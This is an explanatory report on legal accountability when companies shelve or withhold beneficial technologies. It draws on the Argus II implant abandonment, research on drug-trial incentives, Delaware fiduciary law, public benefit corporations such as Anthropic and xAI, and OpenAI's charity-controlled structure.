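# Holding companies to account when profit and public benefit conflict over a transformative technology

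## Why companies drop technologies that work

A company that owns a technology usually decides alone whether to develop it, sell it, shelve it or stop supporting it. Its managers look at what the technology will earn, which can differ greatly from what it is worth to its users. Accountability is a duty to explain such a decision to someone outside the company who can judge it and impose a consequence. Company law, charity law, contract, product liability, competition law and the regulation of public services each create part of that duty, and legislators have recently added safety rules for companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). Courts and regulators shaped most of this law around medicines, transport and energy, well before AI companies existed.

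In this report, abandonment means that a company stops developing, selling or supporting a technology that works, whether or not anyone else is allowed to take it over.

### The Argus II retinal implant

A well-documented case is the Argus II, an implant for blind people from Second Sight Medical Products of Los Angeles. Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris investigated it for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, in an article that StatNano (2022) reposted. The device was for people with retinitis pigmentosa, a genetic disease that destroys the retina's light-sensitive cells. A camera on a pair of glasses sent video to a processing unit on the user's belt, which reduced each image to 60 black-and-white pixels and sent it back to the glasses. The glasses then transmitted it to an antenna on the outside of the eye, which passed the signal to 60 electrodes on the retina. The electrodes stimulated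 the cells that could still send signals to the optic nerve. Users saw patches of light and grey that came and went as they moved their heads. Some could make out the stripes of a crosswalk, while others struggled with the simplest shapes.

European regulators approved Second Sight's Argus II retinal implant in 2011, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 2013. More than 350 people worldwide received the company's implants. Robert Greenberg, its co-founder and former chief executive, said that Second Sight charged about $150,000 for an Argus II in the United States and still lost money, and that the market was smaller than the company had expected. Second Sight was also running trials of Orion, a device that sends signals straight to the visual part of the brain and could therefore help people whose retina or optic nerve is too damaged for an Argus. On 18 July 2019,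 the company wrote to Argus users that it would phase out the retinal implant to focus on Orion. It promised them continued access to customer care, rehabilitation specialists and supplies.

A former engineer told the reporters that Second Sight barely supported the Argus after the letter. In March 2020 the company laid off most of its remaining staff, citing the pandemic's effect on its ability to raise money. Within weeks its equipment was up for auction. It told none of its patients. Ross Doerr, who had received his implant in 2019 and was expecting software upgrades, learned from his rehabilitation therapist that she had lost her job and that he would get no upgrades. When he later developed severe vertigo, his doctor wanted an MRI scan to rule out a brain tumour, but scanning centres had instructions to consult Second Sight first, and nobody at the company answered the phone. Jeroen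 Perk, a Dutch user who wore his system for up to nine hours a day, dropped his processing unit in November 2020 and lost his artificial sight until another patient and a doctor supplied spare parts.

Second Sight could not repair the implant in the eye even while it was in business. Barbara Campbell's failed in 2013 and the company tried to fix it without success, so a company's survival does not guarantee that a new device will keep working. The users' losses in 2020 were limited to replacement parts for the outer equipment, promised improvements, and information that only the manufacturer held.

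After the *Spectrum* reporters made enquiries, Second Sight wrote to users and clinicians offering remote support and a limited stock of processing units and glasses. By then, some users had pieced together working systems from leftover components, according to the magazine's follow-up (reposted by StatNano, 2023), and EEDesignIt reported that a few had their devices removed. Second Sight merged in 2022 with Nano Precision Medical, a developer of drug-delivery implants, to form Vivani Medical. Koff (2026) reports in *Vendors Report Progress with Cortical Visual Prosthetics* that Vivani moved the vision technology into a subsidiary, Cortigent, and announced in 2025 that it would make Cortigent an independent listed company, but then withdrew the date it had set. The Orion project continues, and Cortigent hopes to move towards a larger trial. Six people received the device in 2018 and 2019,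 and after six years all the devices had kept working, though surgeons had removed four of them. Koff does not mention any continuing support for people with an Argus II.

### Other ways to keep a technology from its users

Second Sight withdrew a product it had already sold. A company can also put a useful technology out of reach at other stages. It may never develop the technology, which leaves no users to complain and often no record that anyone considered it. It may delay a product until an older one has stopped earning, as patients who sued Gilead allege it did with a safer HIV drug. Or it may stop work and refuse to let anyone else continue it using the company's patents, software and manufacturing knowledge. A company that withdraws a device doesn't have to block others in this way, since it can hand over the designs when it stops selling.

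Companies that continue to sell a harmful product are often also delaying a new technology. A manufacturer that holds back a safer successor, for example, goes on selling the more dangerous original, so outsiders want it to release one product and stop selling the other.

### Two worked examples

Suppose a company earns 100 a year from a product. A safer successor would cost 300 to develop, would take over all the old product's sales, and would earn 110 a year for five years. The company would gain only 10 a year, or 50 in all, which is less than the development cost, so it waits. A newcomer with no existing sales would earn the full 550, leaving 250 after development costs, so it would go ahead. Economists call this the replacement effect, because an incumbent's new product mostly replaces profits that the incumbent already has.

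The incumbent leaves the harm done by its old product out of its calculation. Switching to the successor would leave it 250 worse off, but it would switch if keeping the old product cost it another 50 a year, for instance in damages to injured users. A rival about to launch would have a similar effect. The incumbent would then expect to lose its 100 a year whatever it did, so if it could launch first, the whole 550 would count as gain. The replacement effect is therefore strongest where patents, or the purchase of would-be rivals, keep newcomers out.

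The replacement effect does not explain why the Argus II was dropped, because its maker had no profits to protect. That case is more like a company with two devices and one team of engineers, which can support only one of them. Device A earns the company 5 a year and is worth 60 to users, counting the price they pay. Device B would earn 40 and be worth 50, so the company switches to B. Users now get 50 a year in value instead of 60. If somebody else ran A, users would get 110 from the two devices together.

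So 60 a year is lost, and the owner's preference for B accounts for only 10 of it. The other 50 is lost because nobody else may run A. An order to stay with A would recover the 10, while letting another organisation take over A would recover all 60. If 60 and 50 are what users enjoy after they have paid, the switch to B even raises the total, from 65 to 90. The switch is then a good decision, and the entire loss comes from shelving A.

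The arithmetic leaves out the new operator's costs. A device that earns 5 a year will attract few buyers, and one that loses money, as the Argus II did, needs funding from a charity or a public body. (GSK licensed its tuberculosis vaccine to a non-profit research institute.) The owner may also have reasons to refuse. Device A might draw customers away from B, or a badly maintained implant might injure someone who then sues the original maker. These are reasonable concerns, but they don't depend on how much the users lose.

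### The cancer drugs that nobody developed

Device A earns little because its owner captures about 8 percent of its value, while B's owner captures 80 percent. An 8 percent share is plausible for a medical product. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) cites earlier estimates that drug companies capture between 2 and 20 percent of the social value of their innovations. The paper itself studies a second gap between private and social returns, which arises when a product takes a long time to reach the market.

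In their model, a firm develops an invention if EML × π ≥ c, where c is the cost of development, π is the yearly profit under patent protection, and EML (effective monopoly life) is the number of years the firm can expect to earn that profit, after adjusting for the chance of failure and discounting the future. Society gains from development if ETL × v ≥ c, where v is the yearly value to society and ETL (effective total life) counts all the years the product is useful, patented or not. The ratio EML/ETL falls as development takes longer. One cause is that patents normally last 20 years from filing, and drug companies file before clinical trials begin. The other cause would be short-termism, if firms discount the future more heavily than society does.

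Without short-termism, the share of an invention's discounted useful life that is covered by its patent is 1 − δ^(20 − t), where t is the number of years from invention to market and δ is the weight of each year relative to the year before. With an illustrative δ of 0.95, the owner of a drug that needs 3 years of trials has a monopoly over 58 percent of its discounted useful life, compared with 10 percent for a drug that needs 18 years. US law returns up to five years of patent life to some drugs, which narrows the gap but does not close it. The two durations come from real prostate cancer trials published in 2011. A private company funded the 3-year trial, which was in advanced cancer, and the National Cancer Institute funded the 18-year trial, which was in early cancer.

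To test whether such delays change what companies study, Budish and colleagues matched US cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival data from a national cancer registry, covering 201 combinations of cancer type and stage. They used survival as a proxy for delay, because a trial must usually run until enough patients have died to reveal a difference. A five-year survival rate that was 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.7 percent fewer trials. There were nearly 12,000 trials for cancers that had spread, where about 10 percent of patients were alive after five years. There were about 6,000 for localised cancers, where about 70 percent were alive, and fewer than 500 for prevention.

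That pattern alone doesn't show that delay deters research, since early-stage cancers might offer fewer scientific openings. But in leukaemias and lymphomas, the FDA accepts blood counts and similar measures in place of survival, so a trial can be short even when patients live long. For these cancers, the negative relationship between survival and the number of trials disappeared. They had about 112 percent more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate, but the two groups had similar numbers where survival was so poor that trials would be short anyway. These results suggest that delay does deter research.

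A long wait for trial results might deter a wise public planner as much as a company, because everyone prefers results sooner. Budish and colleagues therefore compared sponsors. For each 10-point rise in patients' survival rate, the number of publicly funded trials fell by 8.6 percent, and the number of privately funded trials fell by a further 4.4 percent. Essentially all of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor were publicly funded. The sponsor is missing for about half the trials in the data, which weakens the comparison, but this would bias the result only if sponsors' reporting varied with patients' survival.

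Budish and colleagues estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 would have gained about 890,000 years of life if trials for other cancers had been as short as those for blood cancers. Valued at $100,000 per year of life, the gain is $89 billion, with a 95 percent confidence interval from $7 billion to $172 billion. They call the estimate rough and add that it does not measure the distortion in private research investment, because shorter trials would help patients even if firms and society were equally patient. Their data also cannot separate the effect of short-termism from that of losing patent time during trials.

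Williams said the finding does not mean the firms are doing anything wrong, given their incentives (Medical Xpress, 2015). In most of these cases, no board turned down a finished drug and no identifiable patient lost one. So the remedies that Budish and colleagues examine would change the incentives: valid early measures of success, patent protection that starts when a drug reaches the market, and public subsidies for slow research.

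### Why organisations abandon AI systems

*To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026), a paper for that year's conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), is the closest thing to a survey of such decisions for AI. It uses "abandonment" broadly, for any decision to stop building or using an AI system, including one that never worked. Chappidi and Singh identified six groups of causes from 160 academic and other sources: ethical concerns, feedback from those affected, difficulties in development, the organisation's own priorities, lack of resources, and legal worries. They then looked for these causes in two sets of real cases.

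The first set came from a public database of AI incidents and controversies. Of its 2,109 entries, 91 involved an abandoned system. Organisations had dropped 85 percent of these after putting them into use. Ethical concerns were a factor in 81 of the 91, and lack of resources in only four. The paper's text and its summary table give different counts for several other causes. The second set came from 28 practitioners, who described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned and five that they thought should have been abandoned. Across these 17 cases, difficulties in development were a factor in 14, resources and organisational priorities in nine each, and ethical concerns in three.

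The contrast comes largely from Chappidi and Singh's choice of sources. People build incident databases to record harm, so nearly all the cases in them involve ethical problems, and 28 volunteers can't represent an industry. Even so, the survey covers decisions that outsiders never see, and the usual reasons given there are mundane: poor data, a model that performed badly, too little money, or a cheaper product on the market. Stated reasons can also be incomplete. When Stanford took down Alpaca, a language model that critics had faulted for producing misinformation, a spokesperson publicly mentioned the cost of maintaining it.

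Several of those mundane reasons are good ones. Skilled staff are scarce, and engineers who maintain a device with 350 users cannot spend the same hours on one that might serve many more. The evidence that a technology works may be weaker than its enthusiasts believe. Aries Arditi, a vision scientist who was a principal investigator in the Argus II trial, told the *Spectrum* reporters that Second Sight had sold the device to people "relying on hope rather than proven performance". He said the company would not let him publish a study that found weaknesses in the device's vision quality. The company said it disagreed with his analysis and had discouraged him from publishing it. In the follow-up study the FDA required, 30 patients had 36 serious adverse events over 12 years. A better alternative may also be coming, as Second Sight believed Orion was. A rule that simply forbade companies to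 drop a technology would have kept Second Sight's staff on a crude and unprofitable device, and might have deterred other companies from entering the field.

### Who can question the decision

A company's board, the group of directors with final authority over its business, makes most of these choices. A shareholder owns part of the company and usually votes to elect the board. The charter, or certificate of incorporation, sets the company's purpose, its classes of shares and their voting rights. A patent lets its holder stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. In the United States, the holder does not have to use the invention. A licence is the holder's permission for someone else to use it. Standing is the right to bring a particular claim in court, and people harmed by a decision do not always have it.

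Accountability for any of the decisions above depends on three questions. The first is who learns of the decision. Argus users got a letter in 2019 but no notice in 2020, when it mattered more. If a product never reached the market, the people who made the decision may be the only ones who know about it, and they may have written nothing down. Most of the practitioners Chappidi and Singh surveyed reported no set process for deciding whether to build or stop.

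The Argus users had no clear way to challenge the decision, because they were patients and customers. Unless they also held shares, they could not vote for the board's directors, and their claims under contract were uncertain. The day after the companies announced their merger in 2022, the chief executive of Nano Precision Medical said he did not yet know what the combined business would owe the users.

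If the challenge succeeds, a court or regulator might award money, order the company to continue, or let somebody else take over. How useful each remedy is depends on the kind of decision being challenged. The prospect of paying damages can change the financial calculation for a company that is withholding a safer product, but it does much less for someone using a device that its maker has abandoned. Doerr needed technical information about the implant in his eye, and Perk needed a processing unit. Second Sight could have supplied both, or let someone else supply them, without selling another Argus.

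## What the law asks of company directors

Unlike the users of the Argus II, Second Sight's shareholders had a vote. Shareholders can also go to court if they believe that directors have breached their fiduciary duty, which is the legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the company and those it serves. In an ordinary company, it serves the shareholders. Delaware's version of this duty matters most because most public companies in the United States are incorporated there. A specialist court, the Court of Chancery, hears the disputes without a jury.

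### Suing over a shelved technology

Suppose the board of a Delaware company votes to stop supporting a medical device and move its engineers to a more profitable one. A shareholder who thinks the vote was wrong faces several obstacles to challenging it.

The claim belongs to the company, because the company suffers any loss. The shareholder must therefore sue on the company's behalf, in what is called a derivative suit. They must first either ask the board to bring the case or show that at least half of the directors are too compromised to decide whether to sue.

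The court then applies the business judgment rule. It presumes that the directors informed themselves, had no personal stake in the outcome, and honestly believed that they were serving the company. To rebut this presumption, the shareholder has to allege specific facts against one of these points, such as that most of the directors owned shares in a rival device maker, or that they voted without asking what the old device earned. A bad outcome alone is not enough. If the presumption stands, the court will uphold any decision with a rational business purpose, such as moving engineers to a more profitable product.

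A conflict of interest can remove the presumption, and the directors must then prove that the decision was entirely fair to the company. Directors who were merely careless will probably pay nothing, because Delaware allows a company's charter to free them from damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith.

One reason for this deference is that shareholders can spread their money across many companies. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Court of Chancery judge Laster (2024) quotes a federal appeals court on this point. A risky choice may ruin one company and still be the best choice for investors who hold shares in many, so judges would not help those investors by punishing risk-taking.

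The rule also protects a generous board. Laster discusses a company whose board bought back the shares of retired executives at $162.46 each, shortly before selling a business unit in a deal worth about $700 a share. The buyback left $60 million more for the other shareholders, and the Delaware Supreme Court found no breach of duty. Laster thinks the directors could equally have let the retirees keep their shares, if they believed that treating retirees well would make current employees work harder and stay longer. By the same reasoning, a board may spend money on an unprofitable implant if the directors believe that surgeons would otherwise stop trusting the company.

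Shareholders seldom have a motive to sue in any case. In the earlier example, only the shareholders had standing to sue, and the switch from device A to device B made them 35 a year better off. The users who lost device A could not sue.

### When profit must come first

Laster distinguishes the standard of conduct, what directors ought to do, from the standard of review, the test a court applies afterwards. Delaware directors ought to maximise the company's long-term value for its shareholders. But under the business judgment rule, a court will rarely check whether they did. Three cases show where the standard of conduct has had practical effect.

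The oldest case is *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company*, which the Michigan Supreme Court decided in 1919. John and Horace Dodge supplied parts to the young Ford Motor Company and each received a 5 percent stake (Financial History, 2022). In 1916 Henry Ford stopped paying special dividends and announced that he would put the profits back into the company, hire more people and cut the price of his cars. The brothers sued and won, and the court remarked that a business corporation exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders. Lawyers cite the case more often than any other in support of profit maximisation, but Rhee (2023) calls the remark gratuitous, and the court's orders support his view. The judges made the company pay a dividend of about $19 million, but they let Ford go ahead with his expansion and left decisions about products and factories to the company, because they did not consider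 themselves business experts.

*eBay v. Newmark* (2010) concerned craigslist, a website that carried most of its classified advertisements free of charge. eBay had bought 28.4 percent of the company, and Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster, who owned the rest, took three measures to limit eBay's influence. According to the law firm Potter Anderson's summary, *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, the Court of Chancery upheld a staggered board that kept eBay from electing a director on its own. It cancelled the other two measures, a plan that would dilute certain shareholders and an issue of new shares.

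Newmark and Buckmaster had argued that the dilution plan protected craigslist's culture of public service. Chancellor William Chandler replied that they had chosen a for-profit company and must promote its value for shareholders: "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that." *The Corporate Objective after eBay v. Newmark* (2017) notes that many commentators have read this as a decisive statement that directors may pursue only shareholders' wealth. Chandler did not order craigslist to charge for its advertisements, however, and its two controlling owners could keep the site as cheap as they liked, so long as they did not use its mission to justify diluting another shareholder.

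Profit has the firmest legal priority when a board sells the whole company for cash. The cosmetics company Revlon had resisted a takeover by Pantry Pride, partly by giving its own shareholders notes (a form of debt) in exchange for some of their shares. Pantry Pride raised its offer to $56.25 a share and promised to top any rival bid. The board instead accepted $57.25 from the investment firm Forstmann Little, on terms that would end the auction. In return, Forstmann agreed to support the price of the notes, which had fallen. The Delaware Supreme Court held in 1986 that the directors had breached their duty of loyalty. Once they had decided to sell, they had to get the best price for shareholders and could not give up any of it to help the noteholders.

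In a cash sale, *Revlon* can force directors to let go of a technology they want to keep going. A company with a promising drug might receive two cash bids, the higher from a rival that plans to shelve the drug and the lower from a firm that would bring it to market. The board of an ordinary Delaware company may not take the lower bid for the patients' sake. In most of the decisions described so far, by contrast, the directors could have kept the technology going if they wanted to.

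### Monitoring legal and safety risks

Directors must also try to find out whether their company is breaking the law or endangering people. Chancellor William Allen set out this duty in 1996, in a case about Caremark, a health-care company that had paid roughly $250 million over allegations that it rewarded doctors for referring patients. Lawyers now divide these cases into information-systems claims, which allege that the board never set up a way for such problems to reach it, and red-flags claims, which allege that the board consciously ignored warnings. Both require bad faith, so directors are not liable merely because their reporting system was mediocre.

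Courts dismissed nearly all such suits until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its board had no food-safety committee, did not regularly discuss food safety and had no procedure requiring managers to report problems. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the suit to proceed because food safety was the central legal risk for a company that made only ice cream.

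Two years later, the Court of Chancery allowed a similar suit against Boeing's directors to proceed. Two of the company's 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people. The board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, and shareholders alleged that the directors treated the first crash mainly as a publicity problem. The parties settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid to Boeing. The victims' families had to bring their own claims because a derivative suit compensates the company, even when other people suffered the harm.

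This duty applies mainly to companies that keep selling a dangerous product. It does little to help people who want a discontinued product, since it is usually legal to stop selling one that works. An implant maker that dismissed the staff who handle safety reports might be an exception, because patients would still have its devices inside them and regulators would still expect those reports.

Delaware law also treats directors as disloyal if they knowingly cause the company to seek profit by illegal means, however much the shareholders gain. Laster writes that this law rejects the argument, made by some scholars of law and economics, that managers should violate a regulation whenever the gain exceeds the penalty. Company law can therefore help enforce other laws. If a statute requires permission before a company ends a service, directors who deliberately ignore that requirement risk a shareholder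 suit as well as the statute's own penalties.

Delaware's legislature amended its company law in March 2025, leaving the business judgment rule and the duty to monitor unchanged but making it harder to get evidence for a suit. Shareholders of Blue Bell and Boeing had used their right to inspect a company's books to get the internal records that supported their complaints. The amendments largely limit that right to formal documents, such as board minutes and papers prepared for directors, and require shareholders to explain in more detail what they want and why. If managers shelve a project without taking it to the board, those documents may contain nothing about it.

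A second change protects deals in which a director or controlling shareholder has a personal interest, if independent directors or the other shareholders approve them. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld this part in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group* (2026). The change matters less for a decision to drop a product, because such a decision rarely involves a deal of this kind.

### Harm to people outside the company

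James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, tried to make directors answer for the damage their company does to everyone else. He reasoned that sensible investors hold shares in many companies, so their returns depend more on the whole economy than on any one company. He concluded that directors who serve their shareholders must consider how their decisions affect the economy. If Meta makes money by causing greater losses elsewhere, its typical shareholder ends up poorer.

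McRitchie's complaint relied on press reports about leaked company documents. Internal studies had found that Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls, and he alleged that Meta did not act because it needed young users. The board had pointed to $5 billion spent on safety, but Meta had spent $44 billion buying back its own shares in 2021. Institutional investors, most of them widely diversified, held 75 percent of the publicly traded shares. Mark Zuckerberg's fortune, however, was tied to Meta alone, and his 13.6 percent stake gave him a majority of the votes. McRitchie argued that this difference created a conflict of interest, so the business judgment rule should not apply.

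Laster dismissed the case. He held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that one company, a principle he found implicit in decades of rulings. In *Revlon*, for example, many noteholders were probably shareholders too, yet the directors could not take account of their interests as noteholders. Laster did not deny that companies profit by harming others, but he thought regulation and taxes were the right remedies. Delaware could not provide a remedy through company law, he thought, because companies that disliked strict rules could move their legal home to another state.

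Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, long held the same view about regulation. In 2021 he argued that companies had used their power to weaken the political process that produces regulation, so reformers were bound to turn to company law. Laster cites this objection in a footnote but does not answer it. Laster's own point about companies leaving is persuasive for one small state but would be much weaker against a federal law.

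Even if McRitchie had won, the ruling would have done little for people like the Argus users, because the losses of 350 patients are far too small to affect an investor's whole portfolio. His theory would cover harms as large as those caused by a social network or an industry's pollution, but a board could still have abandoned a treatment for a rare disease.

Laster also pointed out that founders can bind a company through its charter. Most charters allow any lawful business, but a charter may restrict the company to a narrow purpose, and a shareholder can then ask a court to declare acts outside that purpose void. His example in McRitchie would limit a company to businesses that do not profit at the economy's expense. A similar clause could commit a company to offer a technology to others before dropping it. Such a clause would be easier to enforce than a general promise to do good because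 it is more precise, but whoever controls enough votes can refuse to adopt it or later repeal it.

DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, depended on this kind of consent. Google bought it in 2014, and DeepMind's leaders then spent years seeking a separate legal structure, arguing that a single corporation should not control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks in 2021, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, and merged the laboratory with another of its AI teams in 2023. Google could refuse because it owned DeepMind outright, and there was no other shareholder to object. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) notes that the laboratory still states a mission to build AI responsibly for humanity's benefit. But the laboratory is part of an ordinary for-profit company, and Alphabet, Google's parent, can honour that mission for as long as its directors see some benefit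 to shareholders.

### The three-way balance

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must consider more than shareholders' returns. Delaware has offered the form since 2013. Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires the charter to name at least one specific public benefit, defined broadly as any positive effect, or reduction of a negative one, on people, communities or interests, other than shareholders in their capacity as shareholders. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

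Section 365 requires the board to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit in the charter. It does not rank or weight these interests, or set a minimum for any of them.

The statute also protects directors in several ways. They owe no duty to the people who are meant to benefit. Their balancing decision satisfies their duty to shareholders and the company if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." This test comes close to codifying the business judgment rule. Owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict who fails to balance properly has not acted disloyally or in bad faith under the rules on damages and legal costs. The company can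 therefore free its directors from paying damages for such a failure, which makes a court order the more likely remedy.

Suppose the company with devices A and B is a PBC whose charter names restoring sight as its public benefit. An informed board with no conflict of interest could defend either keeping A or switching to B. A shareholder's most promising complaint would be about procedure. If the minutes showed that the directors never discussed the people with device A in their eyes, the shareholder could argue that the decision was not informed.

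An ordinary board could also keep A, but it would need to explain how this helped the shareholders, whereas a PBC's board may openly accept a lower profit for the patients' sake. That freedom matters most when the company is being sold. Section 365 makes no exception for sales, so a PBC's directors could presumably choose the lower bid from the buyer who would develop the drug. An ordinary board cannot do this under *Revlon*.

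### Reports and lawsuits

Section 366 of Delaware's corporate law requires a PBC to provide its shareholders with a statement at least once every two years. The company need not make it public, although press articles sometimes state that a PBC must publish a report every year. The statement must set out the board's objectives, the standards it chose for measuring progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. The board therefore assesses the company against standards it chose itself. The charter or bylaws may require more frequent reports, publication or an outside standard, but the statute does not.

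Part of the confusion may come from stricter rules elsewhere. *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, an article in The Decoder about Elon Musk's AI company, describes a yearly public report and an outside assessment under Nevada law. OpenAI's for-profit arm, a Delaware PBC, has also agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware to publish annual reports, according to *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2025–2026* (2026), an annual survey from New York University's Grunin Center. The agreement does not specify which measures those reports must use.

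Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and section 367 requires the plaintiffs to own together at least 2 percent of the company's shares on the day they file. If the shares trade on a national stock exchange, the minimum is the lesser of 2 percent or $2 million worth of shares. Ordinary derivative suits have no such minimum, as a casebook on the legal education platform H2O notes. In 2017, section 367 was headed "Derivative suits". It now covers individual suits too, so a small shareholder cannot avoid the minimum by choosing another kind of claim.

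In a private company worth $965 billion, a 2 percent stake is worth $19.3 billion, which only founders, other technology companies and the largest investment funds could hold. If the same company were listed, the minimum stake would fall by a factor of 9,650, to $2 million. At $97.17 a share, that is about 20,600 shares, which a wealthy individual or a small pension fund could hold. Two percent is the lower of the two thresholds only for companies worth less than $100 million.

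| Company | Minimum holding to sue over the balance |
|---|---|
| Private, worth $965 billion | $19.3 billion (2 percent) |
| Listed, worth $965 billion | $2 million (about 20,600 shares at $97.17) |
| Listed, worth $50 million | $1 million (2 percent) |

Anthropic might go public. Lévesque cites a registration statement that the company filed in 2026, a step companies take before selling shares to the public.

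The beneficiaries themselves have no claim. Under section 365, directors owe them no duty on account of the public benefit, and under section 367, only shareholders with the minimum holding can sue over the balance. If Second Sight had been a Delaware PBC with the restoration of sight in its charter, its patients would have been no better off. They could have bought shares, but $2 million worth would have been hard for a few hundred people who had lost their sight to afford, and the court would still have deferred to the board.

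Restricting who can sue can protect a board from conflicting demands. If a company promises to benefit humanity, everyone is a beneficiary, and people want incompatible things from AI. If all of them could sue, some might demand that the board release a model and others that it withhold it. But this is mainly an objection to giving everyone the right to sue, and it does not justify denying a claim to patients who depend on one company for an implant.

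### Leaving the form

A PBC can also give up its status. Until 2020, Delaware required holders of two-thirds of the voting shares to approve the change. The index of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) still lists a section on special votes for such changes, but the section with that number now covers only mergers involving non-profits. The legislature changed the rules to make it easier for public companies to adopt the form, according to the Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2024–25* (2025), and the repeal also made it easier to leave. The board now proposes an ordinary charter amendment, and holders of a majority of the voting shares must approve it unless the charter sets a higher threshold. The people the company promised to benefit have no vote. *AI Governance*, a guide by the investment firm Variant, lists the simple-majority rule among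 the reasons why the form alone does not bind a company.

xAI left the form with almost no one noticing. Musk had founded it in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, with a commitment to a positive impact on society and the environment. It ended that status on 9 May 2024, while Musk was in litigation with OpenAI, which he accused of departing from its own charitable purpose. A year later, Fortune (2025) still listed xAI among the AI companies with the form, and in May 2025 xAI's own lawyers described it that way in a lawsuit. The change became widely known only when the broadcaster CNBC reported it from Nevada's records, as MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* recounts.

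xAI was private, so no stock-market investors were waiting for an announcement. Nevada's yearly public report might have alerted outsiders by its absence, but apparently nobody was checking. The company did not respond to questions about the change, so its reasons remain unknown.

### Whether the form changes decisions

Courts have offered little guidance so far, and no Delaware court appears to have held that directors of a public benefit corporation breached their duty to balance. There would probably be no such ruling even if boards did no balancing at all, because courts review their decisions deferentially and only shareholders with a minimum holding can sue to enforce the duty.

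Researchers face a more basic problem because nobody has a full list of PBCs. The Grunin Center found usable public data on benefit corporations, the broader category that includes PBCs, in only 13 jurisdictions. Those jurisdictions had nearly 7,000 benefit corporations. More than 3,000 were in Colorado, but only about 1,000 of those were in good standing. Delaware, which the Center's researchers expect to be one of the main centres, publishes no searchable list. Without a full list, it is hard to draw a fair sample of PBCs and test whether they treat customers, workers or unprofitable products differently from similar companies.

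The remaining evidence comes from comparing individual cases. In February 2026, two AI companies that are public benefit corporations gave opposite answers to the US Department of War, which wanted wide discretion over how it used their models. Anthropic refused because it wanted protections against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government designated it a supply-chain risk. OpenAI signed an agreement that it says has stronger safeguards than any earlier agreement for classified use. The Grunin Center concludes that the corporate form did not act as a constraint.

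That conclusion fits the statute, under which a board could defend either answer. But the episode is only weak evidence that the form gave Anthropic's directors extra freedom, because an ordinary board could also have refused and cited the company's reputation. In the days after OpenAI announced its deal, removals of its ChatGPT app from iPhones rose by 295 percent, and Anthropic's Claude became the most downloaded AI app.

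Critics regard the form as mostly public relations. Basis Point Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* calls Delaware's version weakly enforced and full of loopholes, and argues that no one can hold a company to a sweeping promise without specific, measurable goals and deadlines. Lévesque compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three put money before mission when the two conflict, whatever their legal structure. Anthropic's refusal of the military contract fits this general claim poorly, though the surge in downloads shows that a refusal can also be good for business.

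Defenders of the PBC answer that it was designed for directors who already want to pursue a mission. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman stress that a PBC's board can pursue profit, the public benefit and the interests of those affected at the same time. They advised Anthropic on its structure, so they are not neutral, but the statute supports their reading. Strine has also called for much wider use of PBCs.

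The critics are right about enforcement, and the defenders are right that the form gives directors more freedom. That freedom is of limited use, because most of the pressure for profit comes from investors, who can withhold money and vote directors out, and a PBC's shareholders keep both powers. Lawsuits add little pressure, since the business judgment rule already shields ordinary boards except in a cash sale. A board that gives up 35 a year to support an old device may win in court and still lose the next election. Morley and colleagues describe the PBC form as only Anthropic's first step, after which the company gave a separate trust the power to elect some of its directors.

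## Control by a charity: OpenAI

Shareholders in most public benefit corporations can vote out directors who give up too much profit. OpenAI's investors cannot choose the replacements, because a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company that makes ChatGPT. The Foundation's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. If the Foundation's directors think the company is putting profit before that mission, they can replace its board. But this power matters only if they are willing and able to use it, and few people can take them to court if they don't.

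### Why attorneys general enforce charity law

A charity has no owners. It may run a profitable business and pay its staff well, but it cannot distribute the surplus to its founders or directors, and it must use all its assets for the purpose in its founding documents. If it sells an asset to a private buyer, it must get a fair price, so that the money serves that purpose in place of the asset.

If a charity for restoring sight had owned the company with devices A and B, the charity's directors could not have justified switching to B by the extra 35 a year alone. They would have had to argue that B restored more sight, or that the money would pay for something that did. Courts usually defer to a charity's directors much as they do to a company's, so an honest and informed board would probably have won a lawsuit over either choice.

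Charities have no shareholders to enforce these duties, and their beneficiaries are often too numerous or too loosely defined to do it themselves. English law gave the task to the Crown's attorney general, and American states gave it to their own attorneys general. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, where the attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also has authority because OpenAI operates and holds charitable assets there.

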